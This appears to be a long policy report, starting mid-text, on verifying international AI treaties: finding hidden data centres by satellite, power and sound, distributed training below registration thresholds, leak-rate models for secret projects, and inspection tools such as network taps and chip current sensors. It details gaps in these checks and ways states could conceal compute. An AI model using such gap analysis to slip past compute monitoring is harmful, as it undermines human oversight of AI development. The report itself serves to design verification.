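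A small test supports this pattern. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small number to draw conclusions from, and these results don't show how many factories the program would wrongly flag as data centres.

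Infrared satellites measure heat, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run continuously. Other round-the-clock industries may look similar, and clouds can block the view. Landsat-8, a public American satellite, has thermal pixels 100 metres across, each covering five times the area of the 2,000-square-metre building. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a thermal resolution of 3.5 metres.

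### Power supply and network links

Satellite images can show power lines, substations and generators, and a large substation beside a modest building is suspicious. But any heavy industry needs this equipment, and a state can generate power on site. Scher and Thiergart think a state could generate substantial power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make private power plants normal, and therefore less suspicious.

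Grid records show how much electricity a customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, while a data centre's load is high and nearly constant. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and smelters also have high, steady loads. The observer also needs the utility's cooperation, and in the most important case, a hidden national project, the utility answers to the government under suspicion.

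Monitoring network links is of limited use for finding an undeclared data centre, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between machines inside the building, where an outside observer can't see it. The traffic that enters or leaves is mostly downloads and occasional copies of the model, and a state can cut even that. Intercepting it requires access to the country's communications, and its volume alone would rarely distinguish an AI project from any other business.

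Ground sensors can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from the equipment, which is especially useful if the site is underground. They have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

### What observers can find at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten consider these signs together for facilities of four sizes, using manufacturers' designs and American building statistics to judge when a data centre stops standing out. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100e. The results below are drawn from their discussion and apply to facilities that nobody is trying to hide.

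| Size | Satellites (no permission needed) | Aircraft (airspace access needed) | Electricity records (utility cooperation needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e, about 100 MW | Detectable | Detectable, in more detail | Very large load, with few possible explanations |
| 10,000 H100e, about 10 MW | Detectable, mainly from cooling equipment | Detectable, in more detail | Noticeable, but similar to many industrial loads |
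| 1,000 H100e, about 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Closer views settle some doubtful cases | Blends in with cold stores, hospitals and telecoms sites |
| 100 H100e, about 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign | Blends in with millions of customers |

Active concealment makes every detection method less effective. A state can make a facility look like an ordinary industrial building, refuse overflights, and generate electricity off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They also note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

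It is reasonable to treat satellite images and power records as independent checks if a data centre merely happens to look ordinary. But a state hiding one would presumably disguise both its appearance and its power supply, so both checks could miss it for the same reason, which is known as a common-cause failure.

Even without concealment, a facility of 10,000 H100e is at the lower edge of what satellites can reliably find. That limit is uncomfortably high, because a facility of this size is already large enough for the 300-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP described in the first section.

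### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers have asked whether a state could evade a treaty by building data centres on the seabed, where water would both cool and hide the machines. Companies have already built small ones. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates one commercially off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a training run on 100,000 H100e could work underwater and whether anyone would detect it. It uses published data and order-of-magnitude calculations, with no trials at sea.

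Power and cooling would be manageable. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and existing submarine power cables carry far more. It would occupy 75 to 100 sealed pods, each drawing about 2 megawatts, compared with 0.24 megawatts for Microsoft's underwater pod.

Maintenance is much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many repairs consist of reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. Microsoft's underwater servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of servers on land, but they contained no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues do not expect a similar improvement for optical links. They think a wealthy state could compensate with spare equipment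 if it accepted high costs and long delays.

To test whether satellites would notice the heat, Teague and colleagues estimated how much the cluster would warm the sea:

*temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)*

In nearly still water, 150 megawatts of heat would raise the surface temperature by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer does not mix with the water below. Surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in fairly stable seas, so a satellite might detect the cluster in a sheltered inlet. Off most open coasts, currents would dilute the heat until it could not be distinguished from that variation. Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant is rated at about 5,900 megawatts and discharges at the surface.

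Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at twice the mains frequency, and Teague and colleagues put the cluster's total output at 127 to 147 decibels, measured on the underwater scale at one metre. A sensor needs about 75 decibels to pick the hum out of the background noise. If the sound loses 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres) decibels, a sensor could detect it from 3 to 60 kilometres away, depending on the cluster's output. Losses to the seabed make 5 to 20 kilometres more realistic. Territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from the coast, so the sensors would probably have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so an observer could notice the sound without recognising a data centre. Confirming it would probably require a sonar survey by an underwater vehicle, which the host could also detect.

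Satellite cameras and radar cannot detect underwater data centre pods once they are operating, but they can detect their construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a cluster needs, and few shipyards can make the pressure hulls. Repeated maintenance visits would probably be visible too. But a cable laid before monitoring began, or during ordinary commercial work, would not stand out.

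Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely choice than a mine or a disguised industrial building on land. They think land sites may be easier to detect once running, but much easier to build without attracting attention. Their doubts about underwater projects therefore do little to reduce concern about hidden projects in general.

### Training spread over many small sites

The size limits above apply to a single facility, but a project could use several. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they consider that too little to help in finding it. They expect a state to be willing to pay, say, 30% more to divide a project this way.

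Rahman (2026) examined a much more extreme version in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers have proposed a treaty requiring registration of any cluster above 16 H100e. He asked whether a developer could train a large model entirely on sites below that limit, joined by ordinary home internet connections. Each site would draw roughly 22 kilowatts, far below anything in the table.

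In normal training, chips exchange results at every step and need very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their results. This cuts the traffic enormously, but the copies drift apart and some of the work is wasted. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much:

*useful computing = operations performed × efficiency*

Several losses multiply together to determine efficiency, and the largest usually comes from averaging many copies of the model. Efficiency falls further when the small memory at each site forces the developer to train a model that is too small for the computing used. Rahman based the losses on published experiments, extrapolated them to larger runs, and allowed about two years for training.

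On these assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, more than 120 times the cost for ten times the computation. After the discount for model size, the larger run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site. Rahman considers the discount too harsh for models only moderately smaller than ideal, but this model is far smaller than ideal.

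Those 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100e, whereas a single cluster of about 4,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in the same two years, by the arithmetic in the first section. Dispersal on this scale removes the power signature but requires nearly twenty times as many chips to be unaccounted for. Strict chip accounting therefore becomes more valuable, although 75,000 is still well below the public ceiling on China's unaccounted stock.

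The simulator's estimates are better supported for small runs than for large ones. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and its results were somewhat better than the simulator had predicted. But the main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to risk discovery for two years. He considers it a robust conclusion that dispersed training can cross existing and proposed legal thresholds, but he considers the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

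*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, observers could be unable to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade. It acknowledges that nobody knows how far distributed training can keep up with the largest conventional runs.

Rahman proposes that the treaty also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ run would cost roughly half as much again. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, said the cost would nearly double. It also said that chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers made it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret.

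In the full paper, Rahman is less confident about detecting projects run by states. He rates chip registries, memory limits and short-notice inspections as moderately effective against a state, whistleblower programmes as weak, and monitoring of internet traffic as very weak. He argues that combining several measures would make dispersed projects detectable again. This is plausible because thousands of sites need many technicians and purchases, but he does not estimate the probability of detection.

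### Knowing what the machines are doing

Once an analyst is confident that a building is a data centre, Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could be used to determine whether it runs AI. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres in 2024 went to non-AI work. Even a hall full of AI chips may be used to serve customers or to train a model that the agreement permits.

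An agreement that required states to declare every data centre above a certain size would avoid part of this problem, because failing to declare one would itself be a violation. But the rule would also cover data centres that run classified government networks, where Scher and Thiergart expect states to resist inspections. Rahman notes that a regulator who finds a very small site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training operation.

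Photographs and power readings can identify suspect buildings, but they rarely show what happens inside. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect satellite and aerial images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, where people can examine the machines directly.

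## Finding a project through its people, communications and suppliers

A hidden data centre may look like a cold store or a factory from outside, but people had to build it, order its chips and decide what to run on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, lists the people who would know about a large undeclared cluster, including AI researchers, the officials who gave the order, builders, maintenance crews, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and legal staff. It also counts the contributors that developers named in their papers on three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts probably omit most of the builders and suppliers, and the GPT-4 figure omits the Microsoft staff who helped to run the computers.

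Most of these people would know only a small part of the project. A guard knows that the site is secret, an accountant knows roughly what it cost, and an electrician knows how much power it draws. None of these facts distinguishes a forbidden project from lawful military work. An agreement might well let an army run classified AI for drones or logistics, and that army would also vet its staff, buy through intermediaries and forbid anyone to talk. So the verifier needs someone who knows how large the computation is or what it is for, and the state guards those people most closely.

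### What each kind of source can reveal

**Human sources.** An agent is a person who secretly passes information to a foreign service. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, writes that only a human source may be able to supply some information, such as what a state's leaders intend or data stored on computers with no outside connection. He is a former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and runs agents) and writes in his own name. He thinks many people who work in AI have mixed feelings about it, which could make some of them willing to talk. But he doubts that most case officers would recognise valuable technical information if they heard it. An honest agent in a military institute could also report a secret, well-funded language model without knowing whether it exceeds a limit.

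**Intercepted communications** can connect people, sites and companies that otherwise appear unrelated, and sometimes they reveal a project's purpose in its members' own words. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests combining them with financial intelligence on hiring and chip rentals. If the messages show only that a group is secretive and works for the defence ministry, they don't distinguish an AI project from other secret military work, such as missile design.

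**Whistleblowers.** An employee who deliberately reports a violation can explain what the evidence means. Scher proposes anonymous channels, asylum for the whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also considers rewards, but warns that other states may see them as paying citizens to defect.

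Baker and colleagues worry more about whether the whistleblower can get a message out, since a state may watch its employees and tamper with their computers. They propose that employers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. This could work for chip makers and declared laboratories, but a state won't send the staff of a site whose existence it denies. Some sincere reports will also be wrong, because an engineer who sees only one part of a lawful classified project may mistake it for a forbidden one.

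**Interviews.** Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. An employee who knows of no violation may still mention something that contradicts the state's declaration. Evasive answers are harder to interpret, because people doing lawful secret work also have orders to be evasive.

Lie detectors would not reliably identify people working on a hidden project. Scher concedes that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool, though he thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Mulligan cites a newer system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it did just as well there, missing 2% of liars and wrongly flagging 2% of truth-tellers, testing 10,000 researchers of whom 50 belonged to a hidden project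 would flag about 49 of the 50 and about 200 innocent people.

**Procurement records.** Scher and Thiergart expect a covert project to leave a substantial money trail, because it has to buy chips, raw materials and other components. But buyers with military ties are already common. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations building China's AI data centres have documented ties to the military, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. An analyst who treated such ties as a warning sign would have to investigate a tenth of the industry. Equipment that goes to no declared site would be a better clue.

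**Missing researchers.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to a secret bomb project. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly proposes that intelligence agencies watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest secret work. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, which is few enough to follow.

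A researcher who stops publishing today may have joined a military laboratory or a company that keeps its methods secret. If an agreement banned frontier research, many more researchers would stop publishing. Scher speculates that effort in the field would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, at least 18,000 out of 20,000 would leave the field lawfully, and a hidden team of 200 would be hard to pick out among them. A group with complementary skills who all moved to the same town would be more suspicious.

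### Research on a handful of chips

The staff and chip numbers in the examples so far are for a project that trains large models. A state could also break an agreement by doing forbidden research, for example on more efficient algorithms, and Scher explains why this would be harder to find. He cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less than 8 H100e, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. By the arithmetic in the first section, eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and complete 10²¹ operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

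The other half of the innovations needed more. Engineers whom Scher cites also say that many ideas that work well in small tests fail in large ones, and that some of the most important advances bring different benefits at different scales. A team that wanted to advance the frontier would therefore eventually need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. How soon it would need them is disputed. But even if the small experiments produced only better algorithms, these would reduce the number of chips the state had to hide later.

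Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which he thinks may prove undesirable on closer inspection. Eight are aimed at covert projects: whistleblowers, interviews, lie detection, two kinds of intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations, and public statements by leaders that secret AI work is a serious offence even under orders. Twelve, such as resident auditors and automated code review, apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

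He acknowledges that these measures would miss some projects. The measures for declared organisations and chips work only if the state has declared them. Testing AI models for unexplained improvements requires access to the models. Monitoring published research catches only people who publish. Search warrants require a suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, but no member has yet used that right.

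As part of the checks on declared chips, inspectors would review the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. This might expose a hidden team that made discoveries on a small secret cluster and then tried to exploit them on a large declared one, but not a team that used only its own machines. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult problem, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services would probably be the best means of finding covert projects. He doesn't estimate how often they would succeed.

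### A simple model of leaks

The simplest way to estimate this assumes that every insider has the same small chance *p* of exposing the project in any year, and that no insider's behaviour affects another's. With *N* insiders, the expected number of leaks over *T* years is *pNT*, and the chance of at least one is

*chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−pNT)*

Grimes (2016) used nearly the same formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLOS ONE) to argue that a faked moon landing would have come to light within a few years. His yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ instead of *pN*. The two are almost equal when *pN* is small, but his never exceeds one expected leak a year, however many people know the secret.

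Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each was exposed. The American surveillance programme PRISM, with up to 30,000 insiders and six years of secrecy, gives a rate of 4.09 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.2 in a million, from 6,700 insiders over 25 years. The third case, faulty forensic work at the FBI, had 500 insiders and lasted six years after the first internal complaints. It gives 245 in a million, about 60 times the lowest rate.

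For a project that lasts five years, the simple formula gives these chances of exposure:

| Leak rate per person per year | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders | 10,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (near Grimes's lowest) | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 (illustrative) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 (Grimes's highest) | 12% | 71% | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 insiders, the project would almost certainly stay secret at the lowest leak rate and would more likely than not be exposed at the highest. An analyst can make a reasonable guess at the number of insiders from the size of the cluster, and can choose the period, but the leak rate, which determines the result, is unknown.

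Grimes's figure of 4 in a million is a deliberately low estimate. To favor the conspirators, he counted everyone at the National Security Agency as a PRISM insider, although far fewer probably knew of it. If a tenth of the staff knew, the rate is ten times higher, and the chance of exposure for 1,000 insiders over five years rises from 2% to about 18%. An analyst who treats the low figure as typical will therefore overestimate how likely a secret is to stay hidden.

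The paper also contained a mathematical error. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had put a changing number of conspirators into a formula that assumes a constant rate. As a result, some of his curves showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate year by year. The error does not affect results for a constant number of conspirators, including those in the table.

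The correction did not address a more serious objection. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three examples when one rate was over 50 times the other two. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but estimates this far apart mainly show how wide the range is. All three cases are also secrets that came out. Grimes accepts that this may make his rates too high, though he thinks his cautious choices elsewhere more than compensate. Nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets have been kept.

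The cases fit a hidden AI project poorly in other respects. All three are American, and the insiders who exposed them could go to a free press, which insiders in a more closed state might not have. But an insider could expose the project to those looking for it by telling only a foreign intelligence service, and Grimes's data include no leaks of that kind. His model also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but in the FBI case, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public.

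### Why the leak rate is neither constant nor independent

A state can greatly change both *p* and *N*. Screening keeps out the people most likely to talk, which lowers the risk a great deal if a few insiders account for most of it. Staff who live on a closed site have trouble reaching a foreign official or a journalist, but isolating them can also create new evidence, because families and former colleagues notice when people vanish.

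Fear of punishment lowers the leak rate while the security service looks strong, but the rate could rise for everyone at once if the government became unstable. Grimes similarly expects conspiracies that get rid of members to spread panic among the rest, making exposure more likely.

Fewer insiders can knowingly expose a project if most workers don't know its purpose. If only 50 of 1,000 workers understood what they were building, the chance of exposure at the middle rate in the table would fall from 39% to about 2.5%. That estimate may be too favourable to the state. Baker and colleagues note that employees who are unaware of a violation may still know facts that contradict a declaration, and an analyst might combine several of these facts. They also acknowledge that a state might achieve enough secrecy and loyalty for every accomplice to lie.

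These measures affect all the insiders together, so their risks of leaking aren't independent. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a state's security is excellent, with a leak rate of 4 in a million, or mediocre, with a rate of 1 in 10,000. For 10,000 insiders over five years, the chance of exposure is 18% if security is excellent and 99% if it is mediocre, which averages 59%. Averaging the two leak rates before applying the formula would give 93%. This makes the project look much easier to find because it leaves out the possibility that all 10,000 people are unusually good at keeping quiet for the same reason.

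In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes restates the corrected model and calls it "memoryless". With a fixed number of insiders, a project that has kept its secret for ten years is as likely to leak in the next year as a new one. In practice, the likelihood can vary as staff retire, newcomers arrive and security habits change. Defectors have sometimes exposed weapons programmes after years of concealment, so a project that has long stayed secret may still leak.

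### How AI changes the number of insiders and the search for them

AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. Scher forecasts that by the time an agreement comes into force, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. A state with enough chips could then do without most human experts. At the middle rate in the table, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of exposure from 39% to 5%.

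Baker and colleagues also expect automation to weaken methods that rely on people, but they doubt that the number of people involved would fall to zero. Leaders would still have to give orders, and crews to build and maintain the data centre. But many of these people would be builders and technicians, who are poorly placed to tell a forbidden training run from lawful classified work. Baker and colleagues also suggest that states could require AI research systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behaviour, but whoever removed it would be another potential informant.

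AI should also help the people who are searching. Researchers have searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for restricted chips, and language models could make such searches cheaper and extend them to intercepted calls and company accounts. Mulligan explains that software can now find the few signs of espionage in masses of mostly innocent data, which used to take too many people. But his example is a security service hunting foreign spies. The suspected state can use the same software to look for spies in its own camera footage and telephone records, and it has far more data about its own citizens than any foreign agency does.

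AI can also produce false evidence. Mulligan imagines a government that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An agency that intercepted them all could not tell which were real, but an agent inside the government might know. This is one of his three reasons for expecting human sources to become more important. He also forecasts that AI will make technical collection cheap for everyone, so no service will gain much of an advantage from it. AI may also make electronic messages untrustworthy, he says, forcing agents to return to meetings and hidden packages.

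Mulligan himself describes difficulties with his forecast. Fabricators can use language models to invent consistent reports and forge supporting documents, and cameras and small drones will make it harder for case officers to meet anyone unobserved. His claim is also about the value of one more human report to an agency that already has plenty of technical data, which he says is compatible with a fall in the total supply of human intelligence. An agency could therefore accept his argument, spend more on recruiting agents, and still be less likely than today to have one inside a hidden project.

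## What inspections and monitoring of declared sites can show

Inspectors inside a data centre can settle questions that satellites and informants leave open. They can read the serial numbers on the chips, compare the racks with the state's declaration, attach instruments to the machines and question the staff. They need the state's consent for all of this, so an agreement has to specify where they may go and what they may do.

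Some of these methods are decades old. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Scher and Thiergart think states could have joint monitoring of data-centre gates ready in under two years. They also propose pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared clusters. If inspectors could not tell whether the chips were doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would keep checking that they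 were off.

### Hidden work and hidden sites

A state can break a limit in a declared data centre or an undeclared one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues point out that an undeclared cluster could also be in a concealed room of a known data centre. Inspectors could look for such rooms by checking a building against its plans during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

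A state that wants to avoid discovery will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues therefore expect a verification system to be about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose monitoring would expose hidden work at a declared site 99% of the time, but a search would find an undeclared site only 30% of the time. The state would build the undeclared site, and the chance of catching it would be 30% even if monitoring of declared sites were perfect.

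Declared sites still need monitoring because they are the easiest places to cheat. The chips and staff are already in place, and heavy electricity use raises no suspicion. Without monitoring, a state could secretly use 3% of the computing time at a site with 100,000 H100e and complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Good monitoring removes that option and makes it hard to take chips from declared halls. The state then has to obtain chips that aren't on the registers and build somewhere to run them, which exposes it to every other search method.

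### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. In principle, any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance at both declared and undeclared sites, with the others as backup.

The first layer uses **security features built into the AI chips**. A chip could be designed to start only with approved system software and then sign a record of each job it ran. Some versions could work at an undeclared site, because the chip would slow down or stop unless the verifier regularly renewed its licence. These features give the most direct view of a computation, but they have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a security chip made by Intel. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The verifier may also distrust the company that made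 the chips, especially if it answers to the suspected state.

The second layer is **network taps**, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between machines. Analysts compare the sample with the work the operator has declared. Capturing all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware beside them. Taps further from the chips are easier to fit but capture less, and encryption can make their records unreadable.

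**Analog sensors**, the third layer, measure physical quantities such as power draw. The verifier uses them to estimate how much computing the chips have done, then checks whether the declared work accounts for it. The verifier also re-runs parts of that work to confirm the declaration. These estimates may be too imprecise to reveal a hidden run. At a site with 100,000 H100e, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which is more than enough for the 10²⁵ run. Reducing the error might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

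The last three layers are **whistleblower programmes**, **interviews** and **national intelligence**, which the previous section described. They fail if the accomplices are few, loyal or closely watched. At declared sites they also protect the technical layers, because a state needs accomplices to alter a chip design or tamper with a sensor. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that changing an existing chip design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

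One very good security service could weaken all three of the layers that depend on people, although Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". They expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. For now, a verifier with all six layers might in practice be relying only on the three that depend on people, which can fail together.

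### How a check of declared computing would work

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check a data centre's work without showing the verifier its contents. They would place taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Each tap would turn the passing data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the operator would keep the data and declare what work the data came from.

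Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data. If the operator has altered or deleted the data, it cannot produce a match. The data then goes into a secure computing facility. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that both sides supply computers there, re-run the work separately and compare the results. The verifier learns only what the two sides agreed in advance to disclose, such as whether the output came from the declared model.

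The number of checks depends on how much false reporting the verifier is willing to miss:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)*

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with 96% probability. If 1% are false, 300 checks will find one with about 95% probability. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many records the data centre produces, so the method remains affordable at very large sites. Finding one false record may be enough, because a state that wants to stay hidden must avoid being caught even once.

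But a mismatch does not prove cheating, because AI computations can give slightly different results when repeated, and faulty hardware can corrupt a record. Cankaya warns that if the verifier dismisses mismatches as faults, a cheat has little to fear, but if it treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. He suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and agreeing on a procedure for investigating the rest.

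The calculation also covers only work that leaves a record. Taps at the boundary cannot detect a computation whose results stay inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents an operator from sending out the results of hidden work but does not prevent the work itself. The design also requires guards, since a trained model can fit on a storage drive small enough to carry out of the door. It does not cover undeclared computing sites.

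### Measuring the machines directly

Physical measurements can reveal work that leaves no record at the boundary. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He trained software only on recordings of the declared work, which was answering users' requests and idling, and the software flagged any current that looked different.

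In the main test, Kimpson interleaved forbidden training with permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. He also disguised training in four other ways, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained it. Earlier studies in 2026 by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari had instead built programs that learned from examples to recognise training. Kimpson reports that these programs were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but one detected only 43% of training under a disguise that was not among its examples. The other detected between 48% and 88% in a similar test, until its designers added a second check.

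Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Because a large training run occupies thousands of chips, a verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work. The test model had 168 million parameters (the numerical settings adjusted in training), which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who adapted to it.

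More seriously, the monitor depends on reference recordings that contain no training. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and still raised no alarm on permitted work. It still detected undisguised training, so testing it with that did not expose the problem. Inspectors would therefore need firm control of the machines while making the recordings.

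### What works at the end of 2026

States could send inspectors to count chips now, but they could not yet buy a complete system for checking what the chips compute. Some parts of such a system are on sale. According to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, chips already have features for verifying that they are genuine and confirming what code is running in a protected area. But Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could defeat the current versions of these features.

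Researchers have also tested limits on the speed of the links between chips. Training needs much faster links than answering users' requests does, so a suitable limit could block training and still allow ordinary service. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from ordinary service, and the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026.

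Re-running declared work is less advanced. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises one of Amodo's progress reports on verification technology. The algorithms have improved considerably, but Amodo rates server security, the installation of taps and physical audits as "not on track". At the time of the report, nobody had begun testing the re-running method against determined attackers. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their tap in a few months. Taps between the chips would be harder, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic engineering questions that are still unanswered, such as whether the optical signal would need amplifying after a tap splits it.

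| Method | Status at the end of 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, guarded gates | Usable now | Shows where chips are, not what they compute |
| Security features in chips | On sale | Resistance to a state that controls the chips |
| Current sensors | Demonstrated on one chip | Tests on clusters and against adaptive operators |
| Limits on link speed | Experiments and a prototype | Tests in working data centres |
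| Boundary taps with re-running | Designed, with some algorithms developed | A complete system that has survived attack |
| Built-in meters and proof of training | Research | A reliable working version |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones states could use today mostly provide monitoring or administrative control. But the ones a treaty would need most, including meters inside the chips and proof of what an operator trained, are still in research.

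### Choosing which sites to inspect

An inspectorate will rarely have enough staff to visit every declared site. Suppose a state declares 500 data centres and inspectors visit 50 at random each year. If one site is breaking the rules, there is a 10% chance that they visit it. If five are, the chance of visiting at least one is about 41%:

*1 − (450 × 449 × 448 × 447 × 446) ÷ (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 0.41*

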